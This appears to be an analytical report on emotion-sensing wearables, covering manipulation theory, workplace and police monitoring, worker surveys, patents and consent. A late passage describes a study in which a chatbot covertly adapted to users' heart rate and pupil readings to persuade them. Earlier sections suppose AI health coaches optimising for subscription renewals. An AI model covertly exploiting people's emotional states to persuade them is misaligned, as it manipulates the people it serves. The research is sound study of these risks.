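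Evidence that workplace wellness schemes improve health is weak. In the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, economists randomly offered a programme to some of a group of nearly 5,000 university employees and found no significant effect on medical spending or productivity. However, the employees who joined already had lower medical costs than those who didn't. A scheme can therefore save an employer money by attracting and keeping people who are cheap to insure, which gives the employer a reason to want the data even if the nudges make nobody healthier.

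The AI health coaches of 2025 and 2026 bring the loop closer to ordinary conversation. Google began offering a coach based on its Gemini models to paying Fitbit users in the United States in October 2025 and made it available globally from May 2026. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* gives the example question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" To answer it, the software must do calculations on weeks of sleep and activity data. Jetstream reports that users can now log their mood alongside mindfulness sessions, which gives the coach the best available guide to valence. Google's *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*, addressed to organisations, promises that the coach will spot trends unprompted and celebrate achievements to keep users motivated. Google says its promise about Google Ads still holds.

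The coach carries out the sensing and messaging steps of the loop. Google has not said whether it also learns when to send messages from each wearer's responses, or what reward it would use if it did. Motivated users are healthier and also renew their subscriptions, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the coach was optimising for health or for renewals.

Whether the coach is manipulative depends partly on how easily people can refuse it. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, complains that the AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reports that many users had wanted to hide it, partly because it commented on things they had already done. Google added the option after the launch. Gibson cites GlobalData's view that wearables are moving from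 tracking towards acting for the wearer, for instance by shopping for groceries. The same watch could then run both the software that estimates a low mood and the software that places the order.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. They count an influence as hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion offers reasons that people can inspect and coercion removes their acceptable options, while manipulation leaves the options in place but bypasses their judgement. On this account, manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, leading people to act on someone else's plan while believing it is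 their own.

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for nudging based on large-scale data analysis. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges everyone in the same way, whereas a hypernudge keeps changing. The software adjusts the options each person is offered as that person responds, sends the data back to the company for other uses, and revises everyone's options as patterns appear across the whole population. Yeung doubts that a privacy notice and a ticked consent box can make this legitimate.

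Defenders of nudging argue that somebody always has to arrange the choices. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, it may as well put fruit there. They added that people must be able to opt out easily, that the nudge should leave them better off by their own judgement, and that the people responsible should be willing to defend it in public. Sunstein has since accepted that some nudges are manipulative. He considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection.

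Kumar, Aijaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Opacity, Transparency, and the Ethics of Affective Computing* that people need a degree of opacity, the ability to keep their inner states unreadable, to choose whom they share their feelings with. Emotion recognition makes the wearer more transparent while the machine becomes harder to understand. Kumar and colleagues also concede that the technology can support autonomy, as a diary helps someone with Alzheimer's disease.

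### A breathing prompt, a snack advert and an overtime offer

Suppose the office worker's watch detects a rise in arousal at ten in the morning and suggests a minute of slow breathing. The wearer bought a watch that does this, the alert says why it appeared, and the wearer can ignore it without penalty. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not call this manipulation, and Thaler and Sunstein would approve. Yeung's account gives more reason for concern, because it treats a prompt that updates itself from everybody's responses as a hypernudge whatever it recommends. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the company does with the data. If the maker timed the prompts to fall just before subscriptions came up for renewal, the influence would have a hidden purpose, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's verdict could change even if the wording on the screen stayed the same.

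The snack advert arrives at nine in the evening, when the worker's readings and mood log suggest a bad day. It works because people in low spirits resist less well, and it looks like any other advert, so the worker can't see that the moment was chosen. This makes it a very clear case of manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. It also meets the literal definition of a nudge, since the worker can swipe it away and the price is the usual one, but that doesn't make it acceptable. The defence of nudging rests on further conditions, which the advert fails because the company is not trying to leave the worker better off and would hardly want to explain the timing in public. Nudging is also defended on the grounds that someone must arrange the choices, as when a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, but the company didn't have to send the advert at nine.

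The overtime offer is harder to judge. A client signs a contract in the afternoon, the worker's pulse jumps, and two minutes later the employer's scheduling app offers a paid shift on Saturday. Elation can be a weakness here, though it doesn't look like one, because people in high spirits may underrate how tired they will be by the weekend. An employer who waits for the spike is relying on that. The worker sees a routine offer and doesn't know why it came at that moment, so it looks manipulative on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. Thaler and Sunstein's condition is met for some workers and not others, because a worker who is glad of the money on Saturday has lost nothing in their own judgement. Yeung would ask who checks the scheduling software. A spike in arousal could also mean that the worker is furious, and the software could learn that offers are accepted more often after spikes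 without anyone knowing which feeling caused them.

An employer could test whether the timing of an offer influenced workers by asking them to confirm their shifts the next morning. If workers confirm far fewer of the shifts they accepted during a spike than of those they accepted at other times, their mood led them to accept. Requiring confirmation would also undo most of the harm, provided that workers feel free to say no, which pressure from an employer can prevent. This remedy would not work for the snack, because the worker will have eaten it by morning.

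Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account separates these cases best of the three. Yeung's is the better guide to what a regulator should inspect, because the reward and the data flows determine whether a harmless prompt stays harmless.

### Doesn't all persuasion use emotion?

One objection is that if using people's emotions to influence them is manipulation, then nearly all influence is manipulation and the word is useless. For example, charities show photographs of hungry children, and good salespeople notice when a customer is in a generous mood.

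Whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends first on whether the feeling is relevant to the choice. A charity can appeal to pity for a hungry child because the pity responds to the child's hunger, which is a reason to give. An advert for crisps timed to someone's sadness after a bad meeting fails this test because the sadness is no reason to buy crisps. By this test, some older practices are also manipulative, such as selling expensive coffins to the newly bereaved, and that seems right.

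A second difference is visibility. Everyone who sees the charity's photograph can see how it works, and critics can complain that it goes too far. A customer can watch the salesperson's face while the salesperson watches theirs, and can walk out. Someone wearing a watch can't observe the software in this way, and the software may also hold months of records to compare this evening with. Kumar and colleagues' concern about one-sided transparency applies here.

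Exploiting someone's state at a chosen moment is not always clearly manipulative. A bakery that vents the smell of bread into the street at five o'clock exploits hunger in this way, and few people would call it sinister. Most people know from experience how the smell affects them. The smell also reaches everyone on the street, whereas the closed loop finds the hour when one particular person gives in.

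### Whether disclosure helps

If the problem is that the influence is hidden, telling people about it should solve the problem. The snack company could add a line to the advert saying, "You are seeing this because your readings suggest a difficult day."

Experiments on disclosed nudges have mostly studied defaults, the options that apply unless a person changes them. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which medical treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. Some forms had the box for comfort care already ticked, and others the box for prolonging life. The defaults kept their effect when the researchers told participants about them, either before they chose or afterwards with a chance to revise. In a laboratory study of donations to climate protection, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) also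 found that explaining a default's influence and purpose did not significantly weaken its effect.

Defenders of nudging welcome these results, because a nudge that still works after disclosure does not depend on deceit. But the results also suggest that disclosure may not protect people, as does the earlier finding that microtargeted political adverts kept their advantage when people knew about the targeting. A default may still work after disclosure for harmless reasons, such as people taking it as advice or not caring much about the choice. An advert timed to reach people when they are tired and low would still work for a worse reason, which is that they would have to weigh the warning in that same state.

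No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of telling people that a prompt was timed by an estimate of their emotions. A micro-randomised trial would suit the question. Researchers could send a prompt at flagged moments, attach the explanation to a random half, and compare what people do and whether they regret it the next day. If most stress flags are false, as in the workplace example, most of the explanations would be false too, and telling calm people that they seem to be having a difficult day might well worry them. The trial would also need to check for this.

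Even if disclosure doesn't change how people respond to a nudge, people who know that a company times its messages to their mood can complain, switch the feature off or buy another watch, and journalists can write about it. Those responses depend on a notice that people see before the low moment and on a switch that works, and a line at the bottom of the advert provides neither. Such a line also doesn't settle whether the practice is legal, because the European Union's ban on manipulative AI is not limited to techniques that people fail to notice.

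## Monitoring the emotions of workers and the public

An employer can hand out a device and tell people to wear it, whereas an advertiser has to find people who already share their readings. In September 2022 the state-run Beijing Public Transport Holding Group told its long-distance bus drivers to wear wristbands. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing bus drivers have been told to wear wristbands* reports that the devices use emotion-sensing technology to monitor the drivers' state of mind. Global Times' *Beijing distributes emotion-sensing equipment to highway and across-province bus drivers* (2022) puts the number at 1,800 sets.

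### Drivers, warehouses, offices and police

ForkLog's *Beijing requires long-distance bus drivers to wear mood-tracking bracelets* reports that the wristbands record temperature, heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen, blood pressure, sleep and physical activity. They also gauge emotional states such as anxiety and send the data to the transport company. Drivers on some city routes had received them in June, according to China Daily's *Monitoring systems to ensure bus drivers' health on the road*, and as early as 2018 the Transport Ministry had required local authorities to monitor drivers' mental health.

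The company cited public safety, which was a serious concern. In July 2020 a driver in the southwestern city of Anshun steered his bus into a reservoir, and 21 people died. But such events are so rare that nearly every alarm about a distressed driver would be false, and a wristband can't distinguish a dangerous driver from one who is anxious about wearing it. Legal experts warned at the time that the scheme threatened drivers' privacy and could distress them. It is unclear whether the company ever took anyone off the road because of a reading, or whether drivers still wear the devices.

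Press reports in 2018 described another Chinese scheme, at the manufacturer Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, where production workers wore electrodes under their caps. Software was meant to detect anxiety or anger so that managers could adjust breaks and the pace of the line. Companies using such caps credited them with large gains, but outside scientists doubted that a few electrodes on a moving head could detect emotions reliably.

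In 2011, Javier Hernandez and colleagues at MIT had nine call-centre employees wear a skin conductance sensor for a week and rate how stressful each call was. Their software distinguished stressful calls from the others with 78% accuracy when trained on the same person's other days, and 73% when trained on other people. These figures mean little unless we know what share of calls the employees rated as stressful.

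Another MIT group gave call-centre staff at Bank of America badges that recorded movement, tone of voice and who talked to whom. Staff who talked more with their teammates did better, so the bank let whole teams take breaks together, and productivity improved. Managers needed only group averages to make that change and didn't have to single out anyone as stressed.

Many body-worn devices in workplaces measure tiredness or physical strain rather than emotion. Mining companies have fitted truck drivers' hats with SmartCap, a band of electrodes that estimates how close the wearer is to falling asleep. It warns the driver and can alert a control room. In warehouses, devices mostly track movement. In 2013, news reports described armbands that recorded how quickly Tesco staff at an Irish distribution centre filled orders. Newer sensors clip to a belt and buzz when the wearer bends badly.

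British police forces have tried using wearables to improve wellbeing. In a 2025 trial, 120 officers and staff at Merseyside Police used devices that track sleep and fitness, and also received education, coaching and peer support, according to the Police STAR Fund, a police research fund that supported the work. Liverpool John Moores University's *Police turn to wearable tech to improve sleep and fitness* reports that more than seven in ten participants changed their routines. The coaching may have contributed as much as the devices, and a change in routine does not necessarily mean less sick leave, which the university hopes to see.

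The researchers promised to keep individuals anonymous and to give the force overall trends, according to Police Professional's *Groundbreaking police sleep, fatigue and recovery programme receives Police STAR funding*. Liverpool John Moores University's *Merseyside Police chiefs in wellbeing rings study* announced a follow-up in 2026, in which the force's chiefs wear a smart ring that also tracks stress. Anonymity is harder to keep in this study because a force has few chief officers, and an average over a handful of people reveals a lot about each of them.

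### Do safety wearables prevent accidents?

Employers usually give safety as their reason for issuing wearables, and the research is strongest on safety. Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, reviewed 60 studies of devices such as motion sensors, heart monitors, smart helmets and exoskeletons (frames that take some of the load off the wearer's muscles). The devices detected hazards well, including bad postures, fatigue, heat strain and falls. Several studies of exoskeletons and smart garments found lower muscle activity, less perceived fatigue or less heat strain.

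The review found no consistent evidence of a lasting drop in accidents. Most studies were short or took place under controlled conditions. Mendes and colleagues also point to possible harms, such as constant alerts distracting people from their surroundings and people being tempted to rely on the device instead of their own judgement.

Accidents are rare enough that few studies could have detected a benefit. Suppose 2.5 workers in 100 are injured each year and a device would prevent a fifth of those injuries. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need to follow roughly 14,000 workers with the device and 14,000 without it for a year. Small studies that find no reduction therefore don't show that the devices don't work.

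A more basic difficulty is that a warning prevents an injury only if somebody can act on it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, gives the example of a workstation where many employees bend awkwardly. Repeatedly warning each of them may not fix the problem, but an employer who looks at their combined records could redesign the workstation.

The safety case is much weaker for monitoring emotion than for monitoring strain. Researchers can check a heat-strain alarm against core body temperature and a drowsiness alarm against whether the driver's eyes close. They can check a stress alarm only against workers' self-reports, and the two match poorly. Yet a wristband that measures heart rate to prevent heat stroke also collects most of the data a stress model needs, so an employer could add the model later without issuing a new device. This would be function creep, the use of data for purposes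 other than the one they were collected for. Nordqvist notes a simpler example, in which location records kept for safety also show when people take their breaks.

### Why most emotion monitoring at work uses cameras and microphones

The emotion software that employers buy today mostly analyses faces, voices and text. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* describes products that analyse job interview videos, call-centre audio and chat messages. The Atlantic's reporter, Ellen Cushing, tried one called MorphCast during a meeting with her boss, and it rated her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested". Burger King announced in 2026 that it would put an AI chatbot in its employees' headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), the chatbot tracks whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you. It doesn't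 measure feelings, but a manager might easily treat courtesy as a sign of them.

Cameras are more practical than wearables for monitoring workers. *WELD* (2025), a collection of emotion data from one workplace, covers several years and comes from security cameras that were already there. *WELD* contrasts these cameras with wearables, which people have to charge, put on and calibrate. Workers can also take a wristband off or not wear it at all.

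Wearables could still become more common as monitoring tools because so many people already own one. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) discusses a report by Californian research and labour organisations that lists wearable devices among employers' monitoring tools. Some of the monitoring systems it covers keep collecting data outside working hours. Those data could include sleep if workers wear a watch to bed.

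### What workers expect from emotion AI

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports interviews with 15 American workers about how emotion AI affects or might affect them. Emotion AI is software that infers or responds to people's emotions. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes each and took place between June and October 2021. Six participants knew that their employer used emotion AI, including three customer service representatives, a teacher and a healthcare aide. The other nine imagined that the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras, could also infer their emotions.

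The workers' main objection was that their feelings were none of their employer's business. Several compared emotion data to medical records. One social worker said she didn't mind answering a survey about how she felt, because she could decide what to say, but she did mind someone watching how her body responded. Employees wearing a wristband would have less control than she has with the survey, because they can't choose how their pulse responds.

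Participants also described more emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. A customer service representative said that when the software rated her as not perky enough, it prompted her to smile more. The teacher's employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, and she learned to control both so that the software wouldn't detect her disagreement with a lesson plan. She said the employer warned teachers who expressed themselves wrongly that they might not get their jobs back.

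Acting cheerful also protected these workers' privacy. People have long hidden annoyance from their managers this way, but Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotion AI makes workers do more of this acting and makes it less effective.

A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague whom the software flagged for negative emotions and whose employer criticised her for not being warm enough with patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain the readings. The employer then told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The account is second-hand, but it shows how an estimate can do harm even when it is right.

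Only one of the six who knew about the monitoring said the employer had asked for consent, and he said he had to sign to keep his job. An employee probably cannot agree freely under those terms.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and nine of the participants were imagining the situation. The cases also involved cameras and voice analysis rather than wearables. A factory supervisor in the group did see a benefit in detecting fatigue around dangerous machinery, which is consistent with the review of safety wearables. She also feared that software would misread her naturally stern face. That would not apply to a wristband, which does not read faces, though a wristband can misread people in other ways.

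### Attitudes in larger surveys

A larger survey led by the same group found a similar pattern. In a summary for the University of Michigan School of Information, Andalibi describes 395 participants, of whom 289 formed a sample representative of the US population. The other 106 came from an additional sample of people of colour, gender minorities and people with mental illness. After reading about supposedly helpful uses of emotion AI at work, participants described in their own words the benefits and risks they saw:

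| What participants wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| No benefit to them at all | 32% |
| Concern about privacy | 51% |
| Concern about incorrect estimates | 36% |
| Concern about unfair decisions, such as firing or refusing a promotion | 33% |
| Could help them get support for their health | 31% |
| Would change how they behave to suit the software | 8% |

People often don't mention a worry that they would have ticked on a list, so the shares for particular concerns are probably too low. The 8% figure is not reassuring, because the survey didn't ask everybody whether they would act differently.

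Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, analyse ratings from the same survey, so their results are not independent confirmation. A representative sample of 300 people and a second sample of 385 people from minority groups judged 56 scenarios at work and in healthcare. Their judgements were mostly unfavourable, even though every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality. Employers therefore shouldn't expect those two assurances to overcome people's objections.

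People judged emotion AI at work more favourably when it was used for safety or mental health support for a whole group than when it was used to diagnose individuals. The manuscript is inconsistent about whether participants objected more to analysis of faces or of speech, so the comparison is best ignored.

*Feeling unheard* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) covers a separate survey of nearly 600 people in the United States. Comfort with emotion AI was low in all 11 settings, including workplaces, public spaces, border control and healthcare, which scored highest. People of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, but not in public spaces or job interviews. This complicates the general claim that marginalised groups dislike the technology more.

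InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) reports about 70% opposition to emotion recognition at work and attributes the figure to Pew Research Center. The figure matches a question Pew asked Americans in late 2022 about AI that analyses employees' facial expressions. None of these surveys asked specifically about wristbands. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Smart Workplaces* (2025), a study of offices that would adapt to the mood of a group. Most participants were uneasy about sharing data such as heart rate and mood, partly because a manager might see it. They preferred a system that reported only the general mood, which is roughly what the Bank of America managers had needed.

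### What companies have tried to patent

Patents show what companies have considered, which in this field goes much further than the known products. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) examined 86 patent applications for emotion recognition at work. The proposed systems collect a wide range of data, are claimed to reveal what employees feel as well as what they show, and often prompt decisions that affect people's jobs. Boyd and Andalibi warn that such a system can fail without anyone noticing, for instance if it wrongly labels an employee hostile and the manager sees only the label.

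ITPro's *Microsoft patents tech to combat employee stress* describes a patent application for a service that takes heart rate and blood pressure from smartwatches and fitness trackers, links them to tasks such as writing an email or attending a meeting, and calculates an "anxiety score". The stated aim is to suggest a break. Such a service would get a clear reading from the office worker's ten o'clock presentation, but whether this helped the worker would depend mostly on who else could see the score.

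The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance* describes a Snap patent application for software that would read workers' faces and voices. The software would store signs of tiredness, anger or disrespect as "work quality parameters", which employers could use to decide on layoffs and promotions.

Besides Meta's wearable, the Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a republished Financial Times column, describes patent filings by Amazon and Nvidia for inferring emotion from voices or other audio. It notes that most patents never become products. The office company WeWork built a prototype that tracked moods by camera, but an uncomfortable smile was enough for a high score, and the idea never took off. The column cites the consultancy Gartner's estimate that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor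 employees in some form. The estimate covers keystrokes, locations and screenshots, and does not measure how many companies estimate emotions.

Jeffrey Stanton, who studies employee monitoring at Syracuse University, is more optimistic in the column. He thinks that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers involve workers in the decision and never use the results for negative feedback. The second condition is hard to keep because a manager who has seen the scores can't easily forget them when deciding promotions. The European Union has banned most such systems from the workplace, while the United States has no equivalent ban.

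### Devices that people have to wear

Schools, jails and armed forces can also require or pressure people to wear sensors. Du (2020), in *Beijing schools monitor health via bracelet*, reports that when Beijing schools reopened for some students in May 2020, after the first wave of Covid-19, students and teachers had to wear a bracelet that measured body temperature and sent the readings to a teacher's phone; the bracelet did not estimate emotion.

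In 2019, a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, had pupils wear headbands that turned electrical activity in the brain into an attention score for teachers and parents. The school was trying to read children's mental states from a wearable sensor, though attention is not an emotion. Local officials suspended the scheme after a public outcry.

Jails and prisons usually use wearable sensors to track people's location or protect their physical safety. In 2023 Fulton County, Georgia, began introducing wristbands in its Atlanta jail that track detainees' whereabouts and heart rates, partly so that guards would notice a medical emergency. American courts also order some offenders to wear ankle monitors that test their sweat for alcohol. Neither device estimates emotion, but an emotion model could use the heart rate data from the wristband, which detainees can't take off.

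In the best-known military programme, the US Defense Department gave volunteers Garmin watches and Oura rings during the pandemic and trained software to warn them of an infection before they felt ill. Soldiers may find it hard to refuse an invitation from their own command. Changes in resting heart rate that suggest an infection can also come from stress or lack of sleep, so the same records could be used to judge who is coping with the job.

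### Police, courts and data brokers

EFF's cases suggest that police have used records from people's own devices mostly to establish times and movements. Two murder cases used Fitbit data and did not need an emotion estimate. Connie Dabate's Fitbit recorded steps that contradicted her husband's account of her murder in Connecticut in 2015, and a jury convicted him in 2022. In San José, California, Karen Navarra's Fitbit showed her heart rate spiking, slowing and then stopping while her stepfather's car was at her house in 2018. Prosecutors charged him, but he died before trial.

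A prosecutor could try to go further and present a suspect's raised pulse as a sign of fear or guilt. Courts have long experience with polygraphs, or lie detectors, which also record pulse, breathing and skin conductance. In 2003 the US National Research Council found the evidence too weak to justify relying on polygraphs to screen employees. It also showed that when few people are lying, most of those who fail the test are honest, as with the false stress flags in an office. Roemmich and colleagues note that the United States banned most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988. A watch gives a less controlled reading than a polygraph, because no examiner asks questions and there is no record of what the wearer was reacting to.

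Another way to get data is to buy it. In a 2023 study at Duke University, Joanne Kim asked 37 data brokers about mental health data, and 11 were willing to sell her some. The data concerned conditions such as depression and anxiety, rather than continuous records of someone's pulse or mood. An insurer or employer might find it more useful than such records because it needs no further interpretation.

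In 2020, journalists revealed that US immigration and border agencies had bought phone location data from a broker, which let them obtain the records without a warrant. If agencies bought wearable data the same way, there would be no warrant or court file, so the wearers and the press might never find out.

### Sensing a heartbeat without a device

Radio waves can pick up a heartbeat from across a room because the chest moves slightly with each beat, which changes the distance that a reflected signal travels. Breathing moves the chest much more, so software has to separate the two. In 2016 Mingmin Zhao, Fadel Adib and Dina Katabi at MIT did this by looking at acceleration instead of position. If the chest moves back and forth by an amplitude $A$ at a frequency $f$, its peak acceleration is:

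$$a = A(2\pi f)^2$$

If breathing moves the chest by 5 millimetres 15 times a minute, and the heartbeat moves it by 0.3 millimetres 72 times a minute, the movement from breathing is about 17 times larger. But the heartbeat produces the stronger acceleration, about 17 millimetres per second squared compared with 12 for breathing. Real heartbeats are sharper than the smooth curve assumed here, which increases their acceleration further.

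The MIT researchers then used the intervals between heartbeats, together with breathing, to estimate emotion. Twelve people recalled memories that made them feel joy, pleasure, sadness or anger. The system identified the correct emotion 87% of the time when it had been trained on data from the same person, and 72% of the time for people not in its training data. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. These results come from a laboratory where feelings were evoked deliberately, and wristbands also perform best under those conditions.

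Tracking heartbeats by radio would be harder in shops. A customer walking down an aisle moves about a metre a second, which hides the heartbeat's movement of a fraction of a millimetre, and other shoppers also reflect the signal. The technology would work better in a queue or a fitting room. There is no well-documented case of a shop doing this, though customers would have no way of noticing it.

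Walmart proposed measuring customers by touch rather than from a distance. Its 2018 patent application describes a shopping trolley whose handle measures the customer's heart rate, temperature and grip, and could alert staff if someone seemed to need help. The trolley would detect strain but not its cause, so staff would have to find out whether the customer was ill, worried about prices or dealing with an upset child.

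### How people act when they know

People change what they do when they know they are being monitored, though not always in the way the monitor hopes. In 1995 John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb had students enter data while a computer tracked their speed. Monitoring made skilled typists faster and less skilled typists slower. A 2023 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work by Daniel Ravid, Tara Behrend and colleagues pooled 94 samples with over 23,000 people. On average, monitoring made no difference to performance (a correlation of −0.01) and slightly raised stress (0.11). Most of the systems tracked tasks such as calls or typing, so emotion monitoring could well affect people differently.

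*TrustmeWatcher* (2026), which combined computer activity with repeated self-reports from 17 office workers, tried to reduce such effects by letting participants control the recording. This may ease workers' concern, but it leaves gaps in the records wherever someone preferred not to share, so an employer looking for distress would miss many of the most important moments.

Outside work, the best evidence that surveillance changes behaviour comes from reading habits. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on topics linked to terrorism fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Reading the articles was still legal. Someone who expects the police to obtain their pulse records might likewise go to a demonstration without their watch, or not go at all.

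Monitoring with wearables can also change the signal it is supposed to measure. A worker who fears being flagged as stressed may become tense and trigger the flag. One teacher interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues predicted that wearing such equipment would make her angry and raise her blood pressure.

Hiding a feeling may make it easier for a wearable sensor to detect. In a 1993 experiment, James Gross and Robert Levenson showed a disgusting film to 85 people and told some of them to behave so that nobody watching could tell they felt anything. Those people showed less on their faces and their heart rates fell, but their skin conductance and other signs of sympathetic activity rose, and they felt just as disgusted. A wristband that measures sweat might therefore flag an employee who keeps a straight face through a humiliating meeting, even if a camera detects nothing.

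## Why consent to continuous emotion sensing is hard to obtain

Employees can't choose what a wristband picks up from their skin, so their main choice is whether to wear it. Device makers, employers and researchers rely heavily on that choice to justify collecting the data. For it to count as informed consent, people must receive the relevant information, understand it, agree to something specific, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw later. Continuous sensing makes all five conditions harder to meet.

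Suppose one of the office worker's colleagues, who has never owned a smartwatch, gets an email from the personnel department offering a free wellness wristband. Wearing it is voluntary, and anyone who signs up this month gets $200 off their health insurance. An outside company runs the scheme, and its sign-up page has a single box to tick. The page lists heart rate, sleep, movement and skin temperature as the data collected. The company promises to use the data to support wellbeing and improve its services, and to give the employer only group averages.

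Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, put a similar hypothetical offer to 15 people in six small focus groups. The app would collect data from a work device and a wearable sensor, and tell workers about their wellbeing. Using it was optional, though managers encouraged it. The participants were not typical workers, as they were highly educated and mostly worked in technology. But if people with expertise in software, privacy or AI struggle to work out what they would be agreeing to, the colleague probably will too.

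### Information about inferences that nobody has made yet

A wellness company can tell people which sensors its wristband has, but not what software will be able to infer from the recordings in five years, because nobody knows. *HiMAE* (2025), which describes a model for wearable signals, tested whether a pulse recording could help tell normal laboratory results from abnormal ones, and found a preliminary signal above chance. Doctors can't use the result yet, but few people would expect their pulse to reveal anything about a blood test. The participants had agreed in writing to commercial research. That permission is broad enough to cover a search for hidden signs of disease, but it doesn't warn anyone to expect one.

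Companies can add emotion estimates to a wearable after it is sold. Someone who bought a cheap band to count steps can later receive Google's daily Resilience score without any new sensor.

A more precise consent form would go out of date with the wellness company's first new model, while a broad one stays current because it covers almost everything. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research not yet planned, have the same problem. They usually ask for broad consent and set up a committee to decide on later uses, so volunteers agree to a way of making decisions instead of a list of purposes. The wellness company asks for broad consent without setting up such a committee.

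### Agreeing to share a pulse, not a mood

Privacy information helps only people who read it, and few do. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visited. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken half an hour. The terms of service allowed the network to share data with employers and take users' first-born children as payment, and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

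Students trying out a new website had little at stake, so the colleague might read more carefully than they did. A shorter text would not necessarily help, because a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter. Helen Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox.

Wearers also tend to misjudge what the signals reveal. Lev Velykoivanenko and colleagues surveyed 227 people who had used a fitness tracker for four months. The participants correctly guessed that heart rate could reveal sexual activity, but did not realise that tracker data could also reveal things unrelated to the body. Interviews in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025) suggest the same. One interviewee was uneasy about an app tracking location, but not heart rate or gait. Another said that most people see movement data as harmless, even though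 studies have shown that such data can identify a person.

People's answers to a consent request depend on whether they are asked to share a signal or what can be inferred from it. In a 2011 study, Andrew Raij and colleagues asked people how concerned they would be if others learned various things that software can infer from wearable sensor data. Participants were most concerned about conversations and stress, which few people then knew sensors could detect. Someone might therefore readily share "heart rate" but hesitate to share "stress", even though the company would get both from the same recording.

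The wearer of a sensor wristband can't feel it recording, and can't edit what it records as they could edit their answers to a survey. *Synheart Emotion* (2025), a paper on open-source software for estimating emotions, describes it as an advantage that bodily signals are "difficult to consciously manipulate". This helps researchers who want honest data, but it also means that consenting once covers every later moment, including those the wearer would have kept private.

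Wearers often can't correct the result either. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that existing work on the ethics of emotion AI covers who protects the data and where companies may use the software, but not who has the final say over what an emotion means. If the software labels Tuesday as stressful and the wearer remembers it as exciting, the company uses the software's label in its average.

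People may not understand the sensing even when they are told about it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to argue with a chatbot that opposed their opinions while wearing a virtual reality headset that continuously measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received these readings and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it without saying so. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

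Before participants were told about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensor readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, before and after the disclosure, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the readings and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the effect on opinions had changed. One participant who by then knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

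The sample was small, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. The result also doesn't show that the chatbot identified anyone's feelings correctly. When it had the readings and the extra instructions, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have been enough to make it more persuasive. But the participant's remark doesn't depend on any of this. The participant knew which signals the headset recorded and what received them, which is more than the wellness company tells the colleague. They still could not follow how the signals were used.

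### One signal, many purposes

People who agree to one use of their data have not agreed to every other use. *Passive wearable physiology tracks a state-level material-hardship gradient in resting heart rate* (2026) analyses readings from customers of Welltory, a consumer health app. The terms of service allowed research and the sharing of anonymised data, and the decision that this was sufficient was made internally. No independent ethics body reviewed the study, as its ethics statement acknowledges, and the statement recommends an independent review as the next step.

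The researchers released only state-level figures, so the study is unlikely to have harmed any individual customer. But people who installed the app to follow their own health did not, in any ordinary sense, agree to have their data used to map hardship. The wellness company's promise to "improve its services" would allow uses just as unrelated to its customers' reasons for signing up.

Phones ask for permission sensor by sensor, which works well enough for a camera. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study praised the messaging app Signal for requesting the camera only when the user wants to use it. This approach can't separate the uses of pulse data, because sleep tracking, exercise tracking and stress scores all need it. Wearers would need to be able to agree to individual inferences, for example to sleep tips but not stress scores.

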